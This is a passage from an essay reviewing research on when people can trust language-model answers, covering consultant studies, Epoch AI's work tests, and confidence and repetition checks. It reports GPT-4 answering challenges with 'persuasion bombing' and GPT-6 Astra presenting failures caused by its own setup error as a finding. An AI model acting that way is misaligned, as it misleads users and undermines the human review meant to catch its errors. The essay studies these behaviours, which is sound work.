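Reading a recommendation would not have revealed that it was wrong. Other BCG consultants and business students scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing the right answer. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10. After allowing for differences between the consultants, AI raised the score for wrong recommendations by about one and a half points, to around 7, while *right* recommendations written without AI averaged only 6.0. A manager choosing between two such reports by the quality of the argument would often have picked the wrong one. These figures are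 rough, because only 20 of the consultants without AI got the case wrong, but they are consistent with the Dr Fox lecture, where a good presentation impressed people even though the content was unsound.

Skill at the work itself helped. Across all three groups, consultants who had solved the warm-up case answered correctly about 11 percentage points more often than those who hadn't, and consultants with a year or less at the firm did so about 12 points less often than longer-serving colleagues. Openness to new technology made no clear difference.

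Training in using GPT-4 slightly improved results on the shoe project but seems to have worsened them on the brand case. The gap between 70.6% without training and 60% with it is large, but a gap that size could arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence for harm is suggestive. The training taught consultants how to get more out of GPT-4, but the brand case required them to recognise when to stop relying on it. The training may have made them more confident in the tool, or may have helped them get a more polished version of the same wrong analysis. Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not test either explanation.

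### When the consultants pushed back

Users of language models often hear that they should question an answer to see whether the model stands by it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when BCG consultants tried this, in a follow-up paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Stackpole (2026), writing for Harvard Business Review, puts the number of consultants at 244, the same as the number who had GPT-4 for the brand case.

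When consultants challenged its analysis, GPT-4 usually produced more arguments for the same conclusion instead of reconsidering, and appealed to its credibility, to logic and to the user's emotions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that it also flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested. The researchers call this behaviour "persuasion bombing". Skills4Good AI's *Is AI persuasion bombing you* reports that GPT-4 escalated in response to all 132 attempts to check or dispute its output, though such a uniform result would be unusual.

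Many organisations rely on a person to review a model's output before anyone acts on it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, as saying that this whole approach "is compromised". That seems too strong, because about two thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 solved the brand case. Researchers would also have to compare the people who argued with the model to equally able people who didn't to find out whether arguing made things worse.

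Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the research is dated because it used GPT-4. This is fair, since later models may respond to challenges differently. He also points out that a business student might defend an analysis against a professor, and he doubts that the case has a single correct answer. That doubt is less persuasive, because 109 of the 129 consultants who worked without AI reached the answer that BCG's graders counted as correct. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the evidence were ambiguous.

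When a user pushes back, any model's refusal to change its answer is evidence that the answer is right only if the model refuses more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The same rule applied to Goldman's second expert. Suppose a user thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right. If the model defends 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, a defence raises that probability to about 92%. If it defends 90% of both, the probability stays at 80%, however impressive the defence sounds. Likewise, if a model gives in to every objection, its giving in is no evidence that the answer was wrong. The brand case can't be used to estimate these percentages, because GPT-4 usually got it wrong and there was little chance to see how it defended a right answer.

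Pushing back is more useful when it produces something the user can check elsewhere. A consultant could have asked GPT-4 which interview remarks affected its recommendation, rather than whether it was sure, and then checked the interview notes for others. Pointing out a remark GPT-4 had overlooked might well have corrected the analysis, but by then the consultant would already have found the mistake. Stackpole reports that the researchers' advice includes checking the output outside the conversation. Starting a new conversation would probably not have helped much, because GPT-4 went wrong on the original materials, before any argument began.

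### Faults that only the staff could see

Current models make fewer obvious mistakes. Mollick (2026), who co-wrote the BCG study, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of AI "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. He thinks the newest models almost match most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still fall well behind people in some important areas.

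Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for such gaps by testing models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, graders had a list of what they would expect from an employee, and a model's score was the share of the list that its work satisfied. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it.

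In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models. It set the limit on their reply length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusion would have thought the models were weak. A researcher who had run similar tests would ask whether the models had answered wrongly or had been cut off before they could answer.

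In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and produced a chart so crowded that its point was hard to see. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one from the same assignment. Anyone comparing the two could see the difference, but a user who had only the model's chart would need to know what a good chart leaves out to recognise the problem.

Epoch published another round in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests. A few days earlier, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) noted that Fable 5.2 had just set a record on that index. In analysing a data centre,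 two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A report with these faults could be poor research even if every sentence in it were true. To notice, a reader needs to know what good work in the field looks like, including which ideas are already familiar, what a second attempt would have tried and which result should come first. Asking a model to grade the work would not have solved this, because the models rated their own output above better work by people.

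Hong and colleagues give several reasons why ordinary test scores miss these faults. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and often set the difficulty to compare new models with older ones rather than with people. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests.

Epoch's grading reflects one organisation's idea of good work, and another firm might have liked the crowded chart. Employees grading a possible replacement for themselves also have some reason to be strict. These objections apply less to the experiment with the missing answers, where anyone who understands the setup can see what went wrong.

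### When the specialist is the one who is wrong

A specialist who disagrees with a model may be mistaken. If physicists give a model research calculations with definite answers and mark it wrong wherever its answer differs from their own, some of those differences may come from errors in the physicists' solutions.

This becomes likely when the model is very reliable on that kind of question. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time, the specialist is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 calculations, only the specialist would be right about 19 times, and only the model would be right about 49 times. So when just one of them is right, it is the model about 72% of the time.

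In the brand case, the same reasoning favours the consultants. They were right 84.5% of the time without AI, while GPT-4 generally got the case wrong on its own, so a disagreement was strong evidence that GPT-4 was wrong. A disagreement alone is a reason to check, but who is more likely to be right depends on how both have done on that kind of question. A specialist's general standing isn't enough to decide this.

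Disputes over calculations are also easier to settle than many others because people can check the working line by line until they find the mistake. Where a similar check is possible, a novice who hears a specialist reject a model's answer can ask exactly what is wrong with it. Other people can check reasons such as "The interviews say that order won't be repeated" and "the limit cut off the replies". "It doesn't look right to me" deserves less weight from a stranger, but it may still be worth following up, since the nurses who correctly recognised infections in premature babies could not explain how they knew either.

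### Experience with a model goes out of date

Goldman thought the best evidence about an expert was often a track record. A person's abilities usually change slowly, so a good record from last year is still strong evidence. But a new version of a language model has different parameters, so its predecessor's record may be a poor guide to what it can do.

AI systems can quickly become able to do work they used to fail at. The Remote Labor Index tests whether they can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and web applications. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Someone who saw the best system fail in 2025 and never tried again would now be missing out on some good work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable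 chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

Assuming that a newer model is better at everything would be just as risky. In the full results for the same freelance index, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, behind much older systems, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Models released at about the same time also have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored below Fable 5.1 on its software engineering index. A user who switches between them may keep habits of trust that suited the previous model.

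As models improve, the signs of error that users have learned to look for can also become unreliable. In one of the freelance architecture projects, The Decoder reports, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, while the 3D model was still flawed. A picture rendered directly from a 3D model shows many of the model's faults, but here the client would have had to open the 3D file and know what a sound one looks like. Similarly, a user who learned to distrust GPT-4 because it invented facts might become less careful when a newer model stops doing so, and miss that it buried the main finding.

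Users can test each new model on old tasks with known answers, but a few successes are weak evidence that the model is reliable. A model that fails on 10% of tasks of a certain kind will still pass five in a row about 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. It would take 29 tasks to bring the chance of a perfect run below 5%, and few people will run that many tests for every release. Someone with time for only a handful should pick tasks on which an earlier model gave a convincing wrong answer, and should change the details in case the original task and its solution are in the new model's training text.

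## Experiments in which the AI's advice was wrong by design

Researchers can use tasks on which a language model gives convincing wrong answers to test people as well as models. It isn't careless to accept a rare mistake from a usually reliable advisor, so to find out whether people notice when an advisor doesn't know the answer, researchers have to make its advice much worse than usual without telling the participants.

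Some experiments make nearly all the advice wrong. They show how readily people give up their own judgement, including their judgement that they don't know the answer. Others mix right and wrong advice at random, which also shows whether people can tell the two apart.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online so that a language model would probably make something up, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did.

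Participants could always decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank. In Study 1a, people working alone declined 36% of the questions, while those who could send each question to the model declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed anyone who asked for help one of three answers the model had given earlier. In that study, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

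Studies 2 to 4 also measured accuracy, and paid some participants for right answers.

| | Alone: declined | Alone: right | Alone: wrong | With AI: declined | With AI: right | With AI: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payments | 17% | 28% | 55% | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Study 2, payments | 21% | 33% | 46% | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Study 3, no payments | 32% | 28% | 41% | 2% | 11% | 88% |
| Study 3, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% | 8% | 16% | 76% |
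| Study 4, no payments | 35% | 27% | 38% | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| Study 4, payments | 39% | 27% | 34% | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Accuracy in the table is the share of all six questions that a participant answered correctly, with declined questions included in the total. The researchers appear to have calculated it this way, because their accuracy analysis for Study 3 leaves out only one person, and a share of the answers given could not be calculated for anyone who declined all six. The wrong-answer columns show what remains after subtracting the correct and declined shares.

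AI access led people to give wrong answers in place of right ones as well as in place of "I don't know". Among unpaid participants in Study 3, those with AI declined about 30 fewer questions in every hundred than those without it, but they also got about 17 fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. One or two of the 18 stored AI answers were right by the researchers' own list of acceptable answers (a green turtle and perhaps a white football kit), so copying the AI every time would have scored between 6% and 11%. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

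In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. People working alone averaged 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so as a group they had a realistic idea of how little they knew. People with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right.

### What the payments changed

Paid participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore gained them money on average only when their chance of being right was above 50%.

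By that standard, even people working alone answered a little too often. They were right on 42% to 45% of the questions they chose to answer, and under the payment rule they lost an average of 3 to 7 cents over the six questions. People with AI were right on only 15% to 18% of the questions they answered and lost 36 to 39 cents.

The payments made people more careful with the AI. They requested its answer on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3, and they got more answers right in all three studies. But they still seldom declined to answer, which their confidence helps to explain. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, and someone with a true 73.5% chance of being right would gain nearly 5 cents on average by answering. Answering was reasonable given that confidence, but they were less likely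 to be right than they believed.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payments would lead people to decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The second part of the prediction failed. In Study 3, payments raised the share of questions declined by 9 percentage points among people working alone and by 6 among people with AI, but the difference between those increases was not statistically significant, nor was it in Studies 2 and 4. In relative terms, though, the payments in Study 3 had a much larger effect on people with AI, who went from declining 2% of the questions to 8%.

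In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. "I don't know" responses fell just as steeply, so the drop doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

### Whether a better model would have changed the result

The experiment can be criticised for combining a weak model with questions chosen to defeat it. In July 2026 the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right by the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse, but one of the answers marked wrong was sensible. When asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, it said that the figurehead changes from album to album and offered to look up a particular one. The researchers marked all three models wrong on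 the question about Monica's vehicle.

Participants never saw the name of the model they were using. Anyone used to a model that gets five out of six such questions right would have had good reason to feel about 80% sure, and answering with that model's help would have earned them nearly 7 cents per question. Participants may have been confident because they reasonably expected this model to be as accurate as better ones they had used, so the results don't show that they were unusually gullible.

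The results show that recognising one's own ignorance gives little protection once an answer is on the screen. People working alone had to judge whether they knew the answer, and they did this fairly well. People with AI also had to judge whether the model's answer was reliable, and they had much less to go on. None of the stored answers expressed any uncertainty. Someone who knew the films could have spotted some of the mistakes, such as the answer that Monica Bellucci played Monica, when it was Paola Cortellesi. Comparing several replies could have helped someone who didn't know the films, but each participant saw only one answer to each question. The three stored answers about Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, for example, were a monkey, a falcon and a dove (she has a cat).

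Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether advice that is usually right makes "I don't know" answers as rare. If it does, the harm depends on the stakes. With a model that is right five times out of six, always answering is worthwhile on average as long as a mistake loses less than five times what a right answer gains.

Larger stakes might also have made people more cautious. The most anyone could win or lose was 60 cents, although this was more than the basic fee of £0.30. The researchers may also have missed some doubt, because they counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

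### Puzzles with right and wrong advice mixed

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) of the Wharton School describe three experiments in which 1,372 people solved seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Most could consult GPT-4o in a chat window and use it as they liked. Hidden instructions, assigned at random for each puzzle, made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Shaw told PsyPost, for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that researchers should give people a working assistant they are free to ignore, because reading a prepared answer is a different situation. That criticism applies to most of the film experiments, though Study 1a used a live model and got a similar result.

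In the first puzzle experiment, people without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with AI got 71.0% right when the AI's answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Access to the AI raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

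Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own thinking. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. Across their experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong gave its wrong answer 73% of the time.

That figure probably overstates how much thinking the AI replaced. Each of these puzzles has a tempting wrong answer, and the AI gave that answer. People without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the AI would have given the same answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

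The AI was right half the time, and people averaged about 51% with it, compared with 46% alone. If people reacted to each answer the same way whatever the AI's overall accuracy *q*, their expected percentage score would be 71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*), which is above the 45.8% they scored alone whenever *q* is more than about 36%. Surrender can therefore raise someone's average score while causing mistakes they would not have made alone.

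People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. People who enjoyed effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test, were less affected by its errors. Time pressure made people less accurate whether or not they used the AI. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who used the AI at least twice answered 71% of puzzles correctly when its advice was right and 12% when it was wrong.

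### Why feedback matters

In the third puzzle experiment, Shaw and Nave gave half of the participants $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong rather than simply less trusting of the AI. Their discrimination, measured as *d*′, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the others.

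Much of this improvement probably came from participants solving the puzzles themselves. On a puzzle without AI, the paid group scored 64% and the others 42%. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can reject the answer "10 cents" without judging the AI's reliability. Wrong advice still hurt the paid group, whose accuracy was only 45.5% when the AI was wrong.

This experiment can't separate the effect of money from the effect of feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback more directly. Participants discussed five two-answer questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that was told to argue for a particular answer. For some participants, the model had a record of always arguing for the right answer, and for others, always for the wrong one.

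When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of being wrong did not reduce the model's influence. On a question with two possible answers, an advisor known to be always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other answer. But participants needed to see the correct answers to discover that the model was always wrong.

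Kahneman and Klein argued that experts need prompt feedback to develop good intuition. People learning when to trust an AI seem to need it too, and using the AI more is not enough. Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In an experiment that compared advisors, participants relied on language models more than on other people (83% compared with 65%).

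Experiments provide plenty of feedback, but someone who asks an AI about a legal clause or an investment may not find out for years whether the answer was right. They could test the AI on questions whose answers they can look up immediately, preferably questions of the same kind.

### What over-reliance looks like

The way a person works may show that they have stopped checking an advisor's answers, even when nobody else can check those answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used GPT-4 to rank equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted plausible errors in the model's replies and instructed it to stand by them if anyone objected.

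In the trip-planning task, the people who were most influenced by the errors copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. The least influenced pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. They also tended to read the task carefully before using the AI. When ranking equipment, they read the AI's reply and then worked through the list themselves, while heavy users went back to the AI for item after item. In the article task, heavy users moved large blocks of text around, while light users corrected individual words and phrases.

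The remaining pattern, which the researchers saw in nine people, is the most worrying. These people paused over the task, apparently in doubt, then put their doubts to the model and ended up accepting its answers. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", and so already had the knowledge needed to see that matches would be useless there. One participant described explaining their disagreement to the model and said that "it convinced me". The BCG consultants who challenged GPT-4 got much the same response. In the moon task, however, the researchers had told the model not to back down, so the result doesn't show how often a model would do this without that instruction.

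A manager could notice rapid copying without knowing anything about Copenhagen, and users can ask themselves whether they read the task before opening the chat. These signs show only that nobody is checking the advice, and someone in a hurry with a reliable model would behave much the same. Participants had 15 minutes per task, which gave them a reason to rush. Liu and colleagues also say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance from behaviour.

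### What happens to people's own skill

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how regular use of AI affects people's own ability to spot mistakes. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or AI-generated. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The advice in this study was not wrong by design, and the researchers had removed the six items, out of 55, that their system misjudged.

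Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy at telling real news from fake by about 21 percentage points. When they judged new items without the AI straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the fall came from fake items, and people recognised real news as well as before. This is worrying because a user who gets worse at spotting fakes also becomes less able to notice when an AI wrongly calls one real.

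The evidence that AI caused the fall is weak, however. There was no comparison group without AI, so participants may just have become bored, or the last session's items may have been harder. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI use, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness after using the AI explains part of the larger drop. That drop is measured from the test that followed AI use in the first session, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from "before the study started".

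When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do worse on fake items during the conversation but better on new ones afterwards. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but people plausibly learn more from working out an answer than from being given one.

According to MIT News, roughly a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at detecting fake news. These were probably the 18 people who began sceptical of the AI and later credited it with teaching them. One said in the first session that the AI had taught them nothing, and in the last that they had learned to compare a story across several sources. Comparing sources is a sound method, but the test required participants to judge new items on their own, so knowing to check other sources may not have helped. Rani and colleagues report the decline for the group as a whole, so some of the 18 may really have improved.

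## Stated confidence and repeated answers as warnings from a language model

A user who can't judge an answer might hope that the model will signal when it is guessing. In an ordinary chat, the user can look for that signal only in the wording of the reply. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people can learn from this wording.

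GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' internal confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

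On the exam questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% or 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so it held some warning of wrong answers that was missing from the models' written answers.

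In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to add a long explanation, a short one or none. People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

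The models' stated certainty strongly affected people's estimates of their accuracy. But the models wrote "I am sure" because the researchers told them to, even when their internal confidence was low. The phrase is useful only if someone has made it correspond to the model's reliability. To test the effect of such a correspondence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

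However, people who answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answer did no better in this subset. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. Across both experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Such people can take an honest "I am not sure" as a reason to stop or ask elsewhere, but they can't use it to work out the right answer.

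### Three measures of a model's confidence

Researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for each possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If the model gives B a probability of 30%, A 15%, C 10%, D 5% and other words the remaining 40%, its confidence in B is 30/60, or 50%. Open questions are harder because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, each with its own probability. Steyvers and colleagues therefore showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of "true".

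Most chat users never see these probabilities, but they can ask the model for a percentage. The model writes "80%" the way it writes any other text, by choosing likely words, so the number may not match the internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated confidence was less accurate than confidence read from inside the model.

Users can also ask the same question several times, in separate conversations so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so its answers will tend to differ when no answer is much more likely than the others.

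In early results on multiple-choice questions, models' internal probabilities matched the share of answers that were right reasonably well. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports a similar pattern when models chose between two versions of a research summary. Confidence was measured as the difference between the probabilities a model assigned to the two versions, and the models were right more often when that difference was large.

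Stated confidence is a less consistent warning. In a trivia test in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), most models were overconfident, but one version of Claude was underconfident. Several models were better than people at giving higher confidence to the questions they got right, though none was especially good at it. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, stated confidence had no clear relation to accuracy for any model. ChatGPT-5 did best on the exam, but the correlation between its confidence and accuracy was −0.09, indistinguishable from zero. A user who found a model's stated confidence informative on trivia could therefore be misled by it on a medical question.

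### When a model declines to answer

A model's refusal to answer is a clearer warning than a stated confidence percentage, but most tests of language models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found only one that gives credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

The user's instructions also affect how often a model declines to answer. In one test, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of factual questions when given no instructions. When the researchers told it that only right answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, it declined 1.5%. Its right answers rose from 16% to 22% of the questions, and its wrong answers from 21% to 77%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so the refusals were well justified. A user who types "just give me your best guess" may therefore stop the model from giving its most useful warning.

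Asking for caution works less well. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of the time how heavily the test penalised mistakes. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine times the reward for a right one, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Newer models are much better at this. When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025, the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, about 87% of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 gave on a revised version of the test were right.

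Gemini 4 Carbon still has the lowest rate of wrong guessing, at 4%, and Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon at the same level. If 40 questions in 100 were beyond such a model, it would decline about 38 and get one or two wrong, so a novice could rely heavily on its refusals. But the test asks for facts that the model has to recall without searching, so it provides little evidence about tasks in which the model has the facts but misunderstands the question.

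### Errors that repetition reveals

Repeating a question is a good way to detect guessing when the model has nothing definite to draw on. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes someone asking a model three times for a person's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Even without knowing that the birthday is in autumn, a user could tell from the disagreement that the model was guessing.

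Repeating a question also catches occasional slips on easy ones. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4%, so it slipped at least once on about one question in 13. If a model slips at random on 5% of attempts, the chance that two separate attempts both go wrong is 0.25%.

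Asking a question several times and taking the majority answer fails when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it gives that answer 90% of the time, a user who asks three times will get it as the majority answer about 97% of the time, and the repetition will make the mistake look more certain.

An experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how common such repeated errors are. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice, and each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system declined to answer. The figures in the table are calculated from the researchers' reported scores.

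| Model | One answer: right | One answer: wrong | Only if two agree: right | Only if two agree: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, a large gain from asking a second question, although it also removed some right ones. With Claude Opus 4.5 it removed only a third of the wrong answers, either because the model repeated its mistakes more often or because it too readily counted differing answers as agreeing. Even with GPT-5, a quarter of the answers that passed the check were wrong. When two answers disagree, the user has good reason to doubt both, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

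### Familiar words with special meanings

Contracts, manuals and online communities often give an ordinary word a special meaning and define it in one place. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied what happens when a language model reads a passage without that definition. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The distributor therefore does not have to report misuse of a similar name that is not on the list. GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when it was given only the reporting clause, but got it right when it was also given the definition.

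This can easily happen in practice, because software that answers questions about long documents often gives the model only the passages that seem most relevant. In tests on real contracts, Wu and Xiao found that those passages included the necessary definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

A controlled study of the errors used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms included made-up words, common words with new meanings, and common words with their usual meanings. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 four-option questions without seeing any definitions, then answered each question ten more times. The last two columns of the table, which cover a subset of 456 questions, show how often a warning sign picked out the wrong answer from a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, so 50% is chance.

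| Kind of term | Wrong at first | Same wrong answer all ten times | Wrong by majority vote | Disagreement picks out the error | Low stated confidence picks out the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 168 of 461 | 74 | 110 | 56% | 46% |
| Made-up word | 40 of 158 | 12 | 23 | 64% | 72% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 7 | 9 | 60% | 64% |

The warnings were weakest for redefined words, where they were most needed. Low stated confidence was a fairly useful sign of error with made-up words, but no better than chance with redefined ones. Nearly two thirds of the original errors on redefined words also remained after a majority vote over repeated answers. A made-up word looks unfamiliar, whereas a redefined word such as "Trademarks" has an ordinary meaning that fits the sentence. Each new attempt starts from the same passage and the same ordinary meaning, so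 it tends to repeat the mistake.

A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, still had the problem. On the 456 shared questions, it was wrong on 37% of those about redefined words, 13% of those about made-up words and 4% of those about words in their usual sense. But on a separate set of 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning for a word, it followed that meaning 99.8% of the time.

Asking DeepSeek V4 Flash to explain each term before answering, without seeing the source, did little to help. Its accuracy went from 70% to 71%, because it corrected 86 answers but made 79 right ones wrong. When it was given the original definition, its accuracy rose to 97%. Definitions helped less with real contracts. In one set of 1,500 questions, adding the definition corrected 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but made 83 right answers wrong. Definitions sometimes refer to other clauses or exhibits, and some of the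 questions were faulty.

Jev, a model designed to report its own confidence, picked out its errors on contract questions 64% of the time without a definition and 87% of the time with an explanation based on the contract. Stated confidence may work as a warning only when the model has the information it needs to notice that a question is difficult. But the explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the remaining errors may have been easier to spot.

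These experiments probably overstate how often users will meet the problem. Wu and Xiao designed the questions to depend on definitions, and the models had to choose one of four options and could not search the document, ask for more text or decline. Language models also wrote most of the questions and answer keys. When one of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, deliberately including many disputed ones, 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. Removing those 14 barely changed the results, but nobody has checked most of the other questions.

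A user needs little legal knowledge to guard against this kind of error, but does need to know that contracts usually capitalise the terms they define. The user can then look up "Trademarks" in the definitions and give the model that text or, better, the whole contract. Asking the model what it takes "Trademarks" to mean may also help, if the user checks the answer against the contract. A lawyer given only the reporting clause would probably ask for the definitions before answering.

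### Why a second model may agree

For "PGGB", asking three models exposed the problem because they gave three unrelated answers. Redefined words are different, because models from different companies have all learned the same ordinary meanings. On the 456 shared questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was also wrong on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 29%. The overall numbers were approximately these:

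| | DeepSeek right | DeepSeek wrong |
|---|---|---|
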